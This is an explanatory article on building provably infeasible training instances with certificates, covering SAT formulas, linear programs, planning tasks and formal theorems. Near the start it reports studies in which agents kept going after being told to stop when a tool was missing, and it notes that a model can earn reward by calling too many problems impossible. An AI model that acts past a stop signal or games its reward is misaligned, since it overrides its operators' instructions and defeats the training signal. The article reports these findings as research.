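# Generating provably infeasible training instances with known labels

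## What makes an instance provably infeasible, and why training needs such instances

An infeasible instance is a problem with no solution, such as a logical formula that no assignment of truth values satisfies, a planning goal that no sequence of actions reaches, or a false statement given to a theorem prover. An instance is provably infeasible when it has a certificate, which is evidence that rules out every solution and that a simple checker can verify. Researchers who train language models to reason have begun to generate such instances in bulk, because most of the problems models train on have answers.

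In reinforcement finetuning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in the correct answer. If every problem has a solution, answering "this cannot be done" never earns a reward, so the model does it less and less. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, only on solvable puzzles and mathematics problems. Its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of unsolvable problems it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard finetuning could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

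The same gap shows up in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that agent benchmarks mostly assume solvable tasks and reward persistence. They took solvable tasks, removed tools that the tasks seemed to need, and told nine models to reply with a stop signal if a required tool was missing. The models carried on anyway in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a payment task without a payment tool, carrying on cost more than ten times as much as stopping early.

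### Formulas, linear programs, plans and theorems

Most of the material comes from four kinds of problem. One is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which each variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a set of clauses joined by "and". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

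A linear program is the problem of finding real numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints (equations and inequalities), usually while maximizing or minimizing some quantity. Feasibility depends only on the constraints.

In the standard STRIPS form, a planning task consists of true-or-false state variables, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of variables it makes true and a list of variables it makes false. A solution, called a plan, is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

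A formal theorem is a mathematical statement written in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks proofs mechanically. The task is to write a proof that the program accepts.

A formula with two variables is enough to show most of the ideas:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

There are four possible assignments, and each of them makes exactly one clause false.

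| a | b | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | (not a or not b) |
| true | false | (not a or b) |
| false | true | (a or not b) |
| false | false | (a or b) |

So the formula is infeasible. Without the last clause, it is feasible, and its only solution sets both a and b to true. The two versions form a matched pair, meaning a feasible and an infeasible instance that differ by one small edit.

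The label also depends on which values the variables may take. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) uses a standard translation of clauses into inequalities, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The four clauses become a + b ≥ 1, a ≥ b, b ≥ a and a + b ≤ 1. No choice of zeros and ones satisfies all four, so the formula is infeasible. The linear program also allows fractions, and it is feasible because a = b = 1/2 satisfies all four.

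### Why one class is harder to prove than the other

A single satisfying assignment proves a formula satisfiable, and a checker can verify it by reading through the clauses once. Proving a formula unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment, of which there are four for two variables and about 4 × 10²² for 75. A proof can be much shorter than the full list of assignments, as the next examples show, but no known method always keeps it short. Complexity theorists commonly assume that no such method exists, an assumption called NP ≠ coNP. For formulas, it means that no certificate format gives every unsatisfiable formula a proof of reasonable (polynomial) length.

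This imbalance is stronger in planning. A plan is usually short and is its own certificate, since a checker can execute its steps. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, for most planning formalisms, a certificate that no plan exists is exponentially long in the size of the task in the worst case.

This imbalance doesn't hold for every kind of problem. For linear programs, feasibility and infeasibility both have compact certificates. For universal mathematical claims, the imbalance is reversed, because a single counterexample refutes "every x has property P", while a proof must cover every x.

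### The main certificates

For formulas, the certificate consists of an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the clauses that is contradictory by itself, and a refutation, which derives the contradiction from those clauses. In the four-clause example, (a or b) and (a or not b) imply that a is true, because if a were false, b would have to be both true and false. Similarly, (not a or b) and (not a or not b) imply that a is false, which contradicts the first conclusion.

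Adding clauses to an unsatisfiable core never makes it satisfiable, because an assignment must still satisfy the original clauses. Gal and colleagues give the same formula, with different variable names, as the core of a larger instance that also contains the clause (x₃ or x₄). The added clause plays no part in the contradiction.

In practice, refutations can be far too long for a person to read, so programs check them. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAT competitions require solvers to supply proofs of unsatisfiability in formats that have formally verified checkers.

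The linear system x + y = 1 and x + 2y = 3 has no solution with x and y both nonnegative. Multiplying the first equation by 2 and subtracting the second gives x = −1, which violates the sign condition. The weights 2 and −1 are therefore enough to certify that the system is infeasible.

Farkas' lemma puts this in general form. Write the system as Ax = b with x ≥ 0. If a vector of weights v satisfies

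$$v^T A \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v^T b < 0,$$

then the system has no solution, because any solution x would give 0 ≤ (vᵀA)x = vᵀb < 0. The converse also holds, so every infeasible system of this form has such weights. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of both directions.

*The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true* (Johnston, 2026) uses roughly 10,000 of these certificates to help prove that no graph of a certain kind exists. For graphs with 28 vertices, 5,204 weight vectors ruled out about three billion candidate degree sequences, which are lists of how many edges meet at each vertex. Johnston found the weights with ordinary numerical software, which rounds, and then verified them in exact integer arithmetic. Verification for the 28-vertex case took 15.8 hours on a desktop computer and required only adding, multiplying and comparing integers.

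Johnston's linear systems were looser than the original problem. Every graph of the required kind would give a solution, but some solutions may not come from a graph. For 12 vertices, one such system has a solution even though no such graph exists. Proving the loosened problem infeasible therefore proves the original infeasible, but finding a solution to the loosened problem doesn't show whether the original has one. The values a = b = 1/2 in the four-clause example illustrate this too.

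In planning, a certificate can be an invariant, a property that separates the initial state from the goal. Dold and colleagues set three conditions: the property holds in the initial state, every applicable action preserves it, and it fails in every goal state. If all three hold, no plan can reach the goal. Their version also tracks cost, so it can prove that no plan cheaper than some bound exists.

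For example, some starting positions of the sliding-tile puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame are provably unsolvable. To see why, we can count the pairs of tiles that are out of order when read row by row. Sliding a tile sideways doesn't change this count. Sliding a tile vertically moves it past exactly two others, which changes the count by two or not at all. An odd count therefore stays odd, so the solved position, where the count is zero, can't be reached. This short argument covers move sequences of any length.

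A false theorem has no short list of candidates to exclude, but Lean can check a proof that the statement is false. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the example "all continuous functions are differentiable". The certificate consists of a counterexample, the absolute-value function, and a formal proof that this function is continuous but not differentiable.

Such a proof applies to the statement as written, which may differ from the one its writer intended. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a theorem-proving system on a collection of formalised conjectures, and it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is a proved theorem. The formal version was missing a hypothesis, which made it false, so the disproof was valid. As a training instance, the formal statement would have been correctly labelled false, but that label would have been wrong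 for the Poincaré conjecture.

Many datasets of impossible tasks have no certificates. Cheng and colleagues treated a tool as essential if every successful run they had recorded used it, but another route to the goal may exist. Human reviewers checked 283 tasks and confirmed about 94% as infeasible. Peng and colleagues verified their puzzles with exact solvers, programs that always decide correctly given enough time. They checked their mathematics problems with language models and also verified the final test set by hand. Even an error rate of a few percent matters in training, because each such error rewards a false infeasibility claim, a verdict of "impossible" on an instance that has a solution.

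### Too hard, underspecified, timed out

Three other situations look like infeasibility from the outside, and a generator that confuses them with it produces wrong labels.

An instance that is too hard for one model may still be solvable by a stronger one. Peng and colleagues treat solvability and difficulty as separate axes, and give the model one reply for problems that have no solution and another for problems beyond its capacity. If a dataset builder labels every instance that a strong model failed to solve as infeasible, they confuse the two and train the next model to give up on hard problems.

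Underspecified problems differ from infeasible ones in having too many answers rather than none. Shi and colleagues show a problem in which someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. If the integers start at 1, the answer is 7, from the list 1 to 69. Without that condition, other answers also fit, such as 37 from the list 27 to 44. A model in their experiment answered 37 after assuming, without justification, that there were 18 numbers. The right response is to ask for the missing fact or say that the answer is not determined. Calling the problem impossible would be wrong, since solutions exist. Their dataset combines such problems with others whose conditions conflict, and accepts "I don't know" for all of them. This is sensible for teaching caution but does not teach a model to distinguish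 the two kinds of problem.

Finally, a search may run out of time without settling whether an instance is feasible. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes SAT solvers for narrow families of formulas. One correctly reports "unsatisfiable" only after replaying a proof, and returns "unknown" if it lacks the proof data. Another can only confirm solutions and may keep restarting forever after a failed search, which doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. Theorem proving can also end without an answer. *HERMES* (2025), a system that checks steps of mathematical reasoning, tries to prove each step and its negation in parallel under a fixed budget, which can run out before either attempt succeeds. In the h1 runs, Moalla and colleagues saw accepted attempts take up to 95 hours, so a one-day limit would have missed a proof that existed.

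### Three views on how to generate them

A generator is a procedure that outputs instances together with their labels. Researchers disagree about which kind to build.

One approach is to write the contradiction first. Gal and colleagues plant a core such as the four-clause formula and surround it with filler that resembles a target benchmark. The label holds by construction, so no solver has to run and large instances take little compute to generate.

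Others sample instances at random and label them with an exact solver. Random formulas with three literals per clause turn from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable, the satisfiability threshold, and the instances near it are the hardest for solvers. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which poses such problems as sets of English sentences, samples only where the chance of satisfiability is between 0.35 and 0.65, on the ground that instances elsewhere are often easy to guess.

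The remaining approach starts from a feasible instance, called the seed instance, and changes it as little as possible to make it infeasible. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tests models on pairs of minimally different formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gives credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that calls every formula satisfiable scores zero.

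These views differ on four questions. The first is whether a fast generator can produce hard infeasible instances at all. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that, if NP ≠ coNP, any polynomial-time generator draws its labelled instances of an NP-hard problem from an easier sub-problem. The theorem doesn't apply to exact solvers because they take exponential time in the worst case, but that also limits how many large instances they can label. The second question is what clues a generator leaves in its instances, since a model that can spot the planted core doesn't need to reason about the rest. The third is how many infeasible instances a training set should contain and how to reward a verdict of infeasibility, given that a model can earn easy reward by declaring too many instances impossible. The fourth is how far the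 skill transfers, since a model that has learned to find contradictions in formulas may still fail to notice that its payment tool is missing.

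## The case for writing the contradiction first

An exact solver can take hours to decide whether a large formula has a solution, while writing a formula with a known answer takes milliseconds. If a generator writes the contradiction first, the label is certain at any size without running a solver, barring a bug in the program. The generator can also store the proof of infeasibility with the instance for a checker to verify.

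Gal and colleagues compare writing the contradiction first to the method of manufactured solutions in numerical analysis, in which programmers test equation-solving code by choosing a solution and then constructing an equation that it satisfies. Their generator plants a solution in the feasible formulas and a contradiction in the infeasible ones.

### Planting an assignment or a contradiction

The generator imitates a target benchmark, which in the experiments is a collection of test formulas called G4SATBench. It needs three statistics from the benchmark: how many literals the clauses have, how unevenly the variables occur, and how much slack the clauses have. The slack of a clause under an assignment is the number of its true literals minus one, so a clause with slack 0 has exactly one true literal.

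To make a satisfiable formula, the generator works as follows:

1. Choose true or false at random for every variable.
2. For each clause, draw a length, a set of distinct variables and a slack s from the benchmark's statistics.
3. Negate variables where necessary, so that exactly s + 1 of the clause's literals are true under the chosen assignment.

Suppose the planted assignment makes a true, b false and c true. A clause of length 3 with slack 1 could be (a or not b or not c), whose first two literals are true. A clause of length 2 with slack 0 could be (b or c). Every clause has at least one true literal, so the assignment satisfies the formula. Other assignments may satisfy it too, but that doesn't affect the label.

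For an unsatisfiable formula, the generator takes the benchmark's most common clause length w, picks w variables and writes all 2^w clauses on them, one for each pattern of negations. With w = 2 this gives the four-clause formula on a and b. With w = 3 it gives eight clauses, and again every assignment makes exactly one of them false. The generator then adds filler until the formula has the desired number of clauses. It builds the filler around a planted assignment in the same three steps, but draws the slack from the benchmark's unsatisfiable formulas.

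A formula with 250 variables and 1,064 clauses therefore has a core of eight clauses and 1,056 clauses of filler. The planted assignment satisfies all the filler and violates one core clause, which is the fewest violations possible. Deleting that clause would make the formula feasible. G4SATBench has no such assignments for its unsatisfiable formulas.

The certificate stays the same size no matter how much filler surrounds the core. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) writes out the refutation of the four-clause formula in LRAT, a format in which each step lists the earlier clauses it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search. The refutation takes two steps. The first derives "a" from two of the clauses, and the second derives the contradiction from "a" and the other two.

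Seven steps are enough to refute the eight-clause core. Four derive clauses with two literals, two derive clauses with one literal, and the last derives the contradiction. The drawback of such a small core is that a single pass over the clauses also finds it, by looking for eight clauses on the same three variables.

### Generation times and training results

Gal and colleagues timed how long it takes to produce one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula near the satisfiability threshold. They compared this with the time needed to sample random formulas and label them with CaDiCaL, a leading exact solver. The times are medians over 200 repetitions.

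| Variables | Clauses | Planted (ms) | With solver (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 426 | 3.64 | 8.98 |
| 200 | 852 | 7.42 | 525 |
| 250 | 1,064 | 9.32 | 4,080 |
| 500 | 2,129 | 19.3 | about 10⁸ (extrapolated) |
| 1,000 | 4,258 | 39.0 | about 10¹⁶ (extrapolated) |

At 250 variables, the planted method is 438 times as fast as using the solver. Running continuously, it would make about nine million pairs a day, compared with about 21,000 using the solver. For small formulas, the two methods run at nearly the same speed.

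The solver times for 500 and 1,000 variables, more than a day and about 300,000 years per pair, are extrapolated from a curve fitted to the smaller sizes. They also leave out the time needed to produce and check proofs of unsatisfiability, which would widen the gap.

However, the two methods produce different kinds of formula. CaDiCaL is slow on large random formulas because their contradictions are hard to find, while the planted contradiction always has eight clauses. The table therefore compares the time needed to produce a correct label, not the time needed to produce an equally hard instance. A theorem by Yehuda and colleagues implies that no generator this fast can cover all the hard cases if NP ≠ coNP.

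To test whether models learn from such data, Gal and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which represents a formula as a network of linked variables and clauses, on 10,000 generated formulas. It correctly classified 64.0% of G4SATBench's easy test formulas, which have 10 to 40 variables and three literals per clause. Half of these formulas are satisfiable, so guessing would give 50%. With only 200 test formulas, sampling error alone could move the result by six or seven points either way.

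With generic data, accuracy stayed just above chance however many formulas the network trained on. The generic generator also planted solutions and contradictions, so its labels were correct, but it drew clauses without matching the benchmark's statistics. Correct labels were therefore not enough for the network to learn anything that carried over to the benchmark. It's less clear what the network learned from the matched data. Gal and colleagues warn that models may overfit to regularities of the generator, and that matching the benchmark's statistics doesn't reproduce the deeper structure of industrial formulas.

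The generated formulas also helped a little with a different task, predicting good assignments. When Gal and colleagues added 40,000 of them to the benchmark's training set, the share of clauses satisfied by the network's assignments rose from 94.3% to 95.1% on easy satisfiable formulas. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. Predicting good assignments is useful for guiding a solver, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell that no solution exists.

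### Linear programs from a chosen set of weights

For linear programs, the weights of Farkas' lemma can play the role of the core. The construction starts with a feasible system Ax ≤ b. One way to get such a system is to pick a point and then set every limit in b high enough to allow it. The generator chooses a nonnegative weight for each row, collected in a vector y, and a positive number δ. Multiplying each row by its weight and adding the results gives (yᵀA)x ≤ yᵀb, which every solution must satisfy. The generator then adds a row that demands the opposite, with a margin of δ:

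$$-(y^T A)x \le -y^T b - \delta.$$

Adding this row to the weighted sum cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −δ, which is false. The enlarged system is therefore infeasible, and its certificate is y together with a weight of 1 for the new row.

Suppose a factory can make at most 3 units of one product and 2 of another, so x₁ ≤ 3 and x₂ ≤ 2. Adding these with weights of 1 and 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. With δ = 1, the new row is −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −6, a demand for at least 6 units in total. Adding the three rows gives the contradiction 0 ≤ 3 + 2 − 6 = −1. If the demand were 5 instead, the system would be feasible, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 as its only solution.

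The conflict is obvious in this example, but the generator can spread it over many rows. If forty linearly independent rows have positive weights, removing any one of them makes the system feasible, so a proof of infeasibility has to combine all forty with the new row. Multiplying each row by a different positive number makes the pattern harder to see, because it changes the weights without affecting feasibility.

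This construction can reach every infeasible linear program, whereas many unsatisfiable formulas don't contain the core that Gal and colleagues plant. Any infeasible system has a smallest subset of rows that is infeasible by itself. By Farkas' lemma, some nonnegative weights make these rows add up to a false statement, and all the weights must be positive, because otherwise a smaller subset would be infeasible. Each of these rows is therefore, up to scaling, the row that the generator would have added to the others. The rows outside the subset are filler. The generator isn't confined to a special type of system, though it may rarely draw realistic or difficult ones.

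Practical linear programs mix equations with inequalities, and some of their variables may be negative. *Binary Non-tiles* (2009) uses such certificates to prove that certain sets are not tiles, and it states the lemma for these mixed systems. Weights on inequalities must be nonnegative, while weights on equations can have either sign. A generator can therefore plant contradictions in mixed systems the same way.

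*Learning Warm Starts for the Simplex Method from Measured Solver Cost* (Parker, Ripsman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to realistic problems, with a library that generates 129 kinds of model, including transport plans, refinery blends and crew rosters. A user can request a feasible or an infeasible instance, and the library adjusts capacities, demands or budgets to match. Parker and colleagues requested three infeasible instances of each kind, and a solver confirmed that all 387 were infeasible. By comparison, Netlib, a standard public collection of linear programs, has 29 infeasible instances.

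Many of the library's generators attach a certificate that a program can check without a solver. Others rely on rules of thumb, and for these the library can run a solver and retry with new random numbers if the label is wrong. There were no errors in 387 trials, so the true error rate is probably below 1%, but for the generators without certificates this is a statistical estimate, not a proof. The instances are also only partly realistic. Their constraint matrices are about as sparse as Netlib's, but their coefficients typically span about two orders of magnitude, compared with about four in Netlib.

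Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A²utoLPBench*, use a similar construction for feasible problems with a known best value. The problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. They choose a matrix A, a positive solution x and positive weights λ, and then set b = Ax and c = Aᵀλ. Any other feasible point x′ satisfies

$$c^T x' = \lambda^T A x' \le \lambda^T b = c^T x,$$

so the chosen x is optimal, and no solver is needed to establish this.

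A language model then turns each problem into a word problem, and a program checks that every coefficient appears in the text. The proof covers only the algebra. In the factory example, changing "at least 6 units" to "at most 6 units" would make the problem feasible, but the check would still pass because every number would still be there. Anyone training language models on infeasible word problems has to deal with this risk.

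### When a solver can't be trusted with the label

Most linear-programming solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept tiny violations of the constraints. If δ is one billionth, a solver may report a solution to an infeasible system. A checker can avoid this problem by verifying the planted certificate in exact arithmetic.

Rounding causes more trouble in semidefinite programs, which require a matrix containing the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, this means the diagonal entries and the determinant must be nonnegative. The matrix with x and 0 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two positions has determinant −1 for every x, so the problem is infeasible. But if the 0 were 0.000001, x = 1,000,000 would be a solution. Such problems are called weakly infeasible, because an arbitrarily small change can make them feasible.

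*Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility* (2015) points out that the usual certificate doesn't exist for weakly infeasible problems, so any certificate a solver returns for one must be inaccurate. The paper therefore generates infeasible and weakly infeasible instances whose labels a reader can verify with elementary linear algebra. Here the constructed label is more reliable than a solver's and takes less computation.

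### Why integer programs need other contradictions

An integer program has linear constraints but allows only whole-number solutions. It can be infeasible even when no Farkas weights exist, because such weights would also rule out fractional solutions. Bugariu and Müller (2020), in *Automatically Testing String Solvers*, give the example x + x = 3, which has no integer solution but is solved by x = 1.5.

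The planted core of Gal and colleagues behaves the same way, as the solution a = b = 1/2 showed for four clauses. When every variable is 1/2, two literals add up to the required 1. This solution therefore works for any formula whose clauses all have at least two literals, so Farkas weights can never certify such a formula as infeasible.

A proof for integers needs an extra step, such as rounding. In the four-clause example, the inequalities a + b ≥ 1 and a ≥ b add up to 2a ≥ 1, so a must be at least 1 because it is a whole number. The other two, b ≥ a and a + b ≤ 1, give 2a ≤ 1, so a must be 0. The inequalities 2a ≥ 1 and 2a ≤ 1 contradict each other only after this rounding.

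A generator for integer programs can still plant Farkas weights, because a system without real solutions has no integer solutions either. But an ordinary linear-programming solver would then detect the infeasibility quickly. To avoid this, the generator can plant a contradiction that arises only when the variables must be integers. The simplest is an equation with even coefficients and an odd total, such as 2x + 4y = 7.

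### Formulas that a mathematical argument rules out

Some families of formulas are infeasible because they encode a false mathematical claim. The best known is the pigeonhole formula, which claims that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The variable p_ij means that pigeon i is in hole j. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) writes the claim with two kinds of clause:

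- For each pigeon i, the clause (p_i1 or p_i2 or … or p_in) puts it in at least one hole.
- For each hole k and each pair of pigeons i and j, the clause (not p_ik or not p_jk) keeps them from sharing it.

The pigeonhole formula has 6 variables and 9 clauses for three pigeons and two holes, and 110 variables and 561 clauses for eleven pigeons and ten holes. It is infeasible at every size because there is always one more pigeon than there are holes.

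This family also shows that a formula can be trivial to label but hard to solve. The survey cites a 1985 theorem by Armin Haken that these formulas have no polynomial-size proofs in resolution, the clause-by-clause reasoning behind most SAT solvers. Resolution has no direct way to count, so any proof must contain extremely long clauses.

The difficulty depends on the language of the proof. Suppose we replace the clauses about pairs with one inequality per hole, which limits the sum of that hole's variables to at most 1. Adding the inequalities for the pigeons shows that the variables total at least n + 1, and adding those for the holes shows that they total at most n, so Farkas weights of 1 on every row prove infeasibility. With the original clauses about pairs, no Farkas weights can prove infeasibility for two or more holes, because setting every variable to 1/n satisfies all the constraints.

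Proof formats with stronger steps also help. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) uses the DRAT format, which allows steps that don't follow logically from the earlier clauses, as long as they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. With such steps, pigeonhole formulas have proofs of polynomial size.

The pigeonhole family has little variety as training data, since there is only one formula for each number of holes, apart from renaming and reordering. Tseitin formulas are more flexible. Each starts from a graph whose vertices have charges of 0 or 1. Each edge is a variable, and the number of true edges at a vertex must be odd if its charge is 1 and even if it is 0. Adding these numbers over all vertices counts every true edge twice, so the total is even, and the formula is infeasible if the charges add up to an odd number.

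In a triangle with a charge of 1 at every corner, for example, exactly one of the two edges at each corner must be true, so all three edges would need different truth values, which is impossible with only two values. But if every charge is 0, as on the grids in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025), making every edge false solves the formula. A generator can therefore draw any connected graph and set the label by choosing the charges.

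A probability argument can also supply labels. *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026) notes that random formulas with w literals per clause are almost surely unsatisfiable, as they grow, once they have at least 2^w clauses per variable. With three literals per clause and eight clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

$$\left(2 \times (7/8)^8\right)^n \approx 0.687^n.$$

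For 100 variables, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the chance of a wrong label is negligible. The formula has no planted core, but it also has no known certificate and lies far above the satisfiability threshold.

### Fusing formulas to test solvers

Around 2020, researchers testing SMT solvers for bugs faced another form of the labelling problem. They needed formulas with known answers, but they couldn't take the answers from the solver they were testing. SMT solvers extend SAT to formulas about numbers, strings of text and other data.

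Bugariu and Müller start with two equivalent statements A and B about strings and write "not A, and B", which can't be true. They then make the contradiction longer. For instance, the formula "x ≠ 0 and x = 0" becomes

x ≠ 0 and x′ = 0 and 2x′ − x′ = x.

All three parts are now necessary, because dropping any one makes the formula satisfiable. The program builds the contradiction itself, so the smallest unsatisfiable core is already known. The program can also add redundant parts as filler.

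These formulas were hard for the solvers of the time. Of 458 unsatisfiable test formulas, the solver CVC4 failed to finish 309 within 15 seconds. Another solver, Z3str3, wrongly reported 15 of them as satisfiable. A dataset builder who relied on CVC4 would have had no label for most of the formulas, and one who relied on Z3str3 would have had some wrong labels.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, build new formulas by fusing two old ones with the same status. For two unsatisfiable formulas that share no variables, the steps are:

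1. Join the formulas with "or".
2. Pick a variable x from the first and y from the second, and introduce a new variable z, defined for example by z = x + y.
3. Replace some occurrences of x with z − y, and some occurrences of y with z − x.
4. Add the equation z = x + y as a further condition.

Take "x > 0 and x < 0" and "y > 1 and y < 1". One possible result is

((x > 0 and z − y < 0) or (y > 1 and z − x < 1)) and z = x + y.

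The last equation makes z − y equal to x and z − x equal to y, so any solution would satisfy one of the original formulas, which is impossible. Without that equation, x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 would be a solution, so leaving out the fourth step would produce a wrong label.

"Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion" describes a tool that generated about 800 million formulas in four months and found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, in which the solver gave a wrong answer. Both solvers wrongly answered "satisfiable" on one unsatisfiable string formula, so comparing their answers wouldn't have revealed the error.

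Mixing the variables mattered. When Winterer and colleagues joined the original formulas without the new variable, they reproduced only 5 of 50 bugs. This suggests that a contradiction tests a solver better when it shares variables with the rest of the formula, although a formula that exposes a bug isn't necessarily hard to solve.

Fusion starts from formulas with known labels. Winterer and colleagues used the solver Z3 to label about 75,000 existing formulas and cross-checked the results with another solver, CVC4. Fusion preserves these labels without further solver calls, but it would also pass any labeling mistakes on to the new formulas.

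## The case for sampling instances and letting an exact solver label them

A generator can also draw instances at random and use an exact solver to label each one feasible or infeasible. Both kinds then come from the same sampling process. The generator inserts nothing to make an instance infeasible, so a model has fewer artifacts it could use to guess the label.

Gal and colleagues plant a core of eight clauses on three variables. In a random formula with 250 variables and 1,064 clauses, the chance that all eight appear on some set of three variables is about 10⁻²⁸, so detecting this core would not help a model trained on random formulas. Surface features can still predict the label, but only if they are related to feasibility in the sampled population. A formula with more clauses, for example, is less likely to have a solution.

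### Sampling at the satisfiability threshold

A generator draws a random formula with three literals per clause by fixing the number of variables and picking each clause at random from all possible clauses. Almost every large formula is satisfiable at 3 clauses per variable, and almost none is at 6. If a dataset mixes these two ratios, a model can predict the label by counting clauses, even though every label is correct. Sampling at a single ratio removes this clue.

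The best ratio is the satisfiability threshold, which lies between 4.26 and 4.27 clauses per variable. In small formulas the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual, so a dataset builder may have to measure where the two classes balance.

Sampling a balanced mix of feasible and infeasible instances saves solver time. If a share p of the samples is infeasible, finding an infeasible one takes 1/p draws on average. Near the threshold, that is about two draws. Well below it, p shrinks towards zero as formulas grow, and the solver may have to check thousands of satisfiable formulas before finding an unsatisfiable one.

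The average number of solutions is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. For a formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses, it is

$$2^{100} \times (7/8)^{427} \approx 220{,}000.$$

Yet a large share of such formulas have no solution. The average is high because some of the others have enormous numbers of solutions.

Formulas near the threshold are also slow to solve. A typical exact solver guesses the value of a variable, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Well below the threshold, so many assignments work that the solver soon finds one. Well above it, most guesses quickly violate some clause, so the solver can abandon the branch. In between, solutions are rare or absent and contradictions appear only after many guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that the median number of guesses the solver MiniSat made on 75-variable formulas peaked near the threshold.

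Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, timed six solvers on threshold formulas of increasing size. For the three exact solvers, the median time grew exponentially, and they solved satisfiable formulas faster than unsatisfiable ones, mostly by a constant factor. The other three solvers look for a solution by changing one assignment step by step, and can't prove that none exists. Their median time grew only polynomially. Large satisfiable formulas can therefore be labeled in much less time than large unsatisfiable ones, which need an exact solver.

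Benchmark designers often sample formulas near the threshold because they are difficult there. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) reports that G4SATBench does this for its random formulas so that all of them are challenging. Other collections cover a wider range of ratios. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) use one whose formulas with three literals per clause have between 3.0 and 5.0 clauses per variable. A wide range is useful for their task, which is to find satisfying assignments. If the labels were yes or no, a model could predict many of them from the ratio alone.

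### Finding the threshold for English sentences

Outside standard problems such as SAT, nobody may know in advance where the two classes balance. *Natural Language Satisfiability* finds the region by experiment for five fragments of English, each defined by a list of sentence templates. The simplest fragment can express this contradiction:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- No beekeeper is a carpenter.
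- Some artist is a carpenter.

Richer fragments add relative clauses, verbs such as "admires", and pronouns. The generator picks templates at random, fills them with random nouns and verbs, translates the sentences into logic, and runs the theorem prover Z3. Repeating this for many combinations of sizes gives the share of satisfiable sets for each combination.

For the two fragments without such verbs, the classes balance in a narrow range of sentence-to-noun ratios. For the other three, the number of sentences per verb matters too, so the balanced region is two-dimensional. The final dataset has 120,000 training examples for each fragment, all from the region where the classes roughly balance, and half of them are satisfiable.

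Z3 took much longer on instances from this region than on ordinary random ones, but the paper acknowledges that some instances may still be trivial. One of its training results supports this concern. T5-large, a language model from 2019, reached 70.1% on the richest fragment after training on that fragment alone. Adding the same number of examples from each of the other four fragments raised this to 82.2%. A likely reason is that the richest fragment includes all the simpler templates, so many of its contradictions involve only simple sentences. A random set of sentences can contain a short contradiction like the one above, whichever region the generator samples from.

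The method also requires an exact solver to exist. No program can decide satisfiability for every formula of first-order logic, but the five fragments are decidable.

### Rejection sampling for the Game of 24

A generator can also balance the classes without finding a threshold, by discarding instances until it has enough of each. This is called rejection sampling. Peng and colleagues use it for the Game of 24, one of the puzzles in their dataset UnsolvableQA. The player has to make 24 from a few given numbers, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The generator works as follows:

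1. Draw four, five or six whole numbers between 1 and 13.
2. List every expression tree, which is a way of ordering the numbers, placing the brackets and choosing the operations.
3. Evaluate each tree. If one gives 24, label the puzzle solvable and store the expression. If none does, label it unsolvable.
4. Keep the puzzle if it has the label needed, and otherwise draw again.

For four numbers there are 24 orders, 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 choices of operations, which makes 7,680 trees. For six numbers there are about 31 million. Many trees are equivalent, but a computer can evaluate them all even without removing duplicates, so the search always determines whether an instance is solvable.

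The program calculates with exact fractions, because rounding could produce wrong labels. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). In exact arithmetic the bracket is 1/3 and the result is 24. In floating-point arithmetic the result is 23.99999999999999, so a program that tests for exactly 24 would label the puzzle unsolvable.

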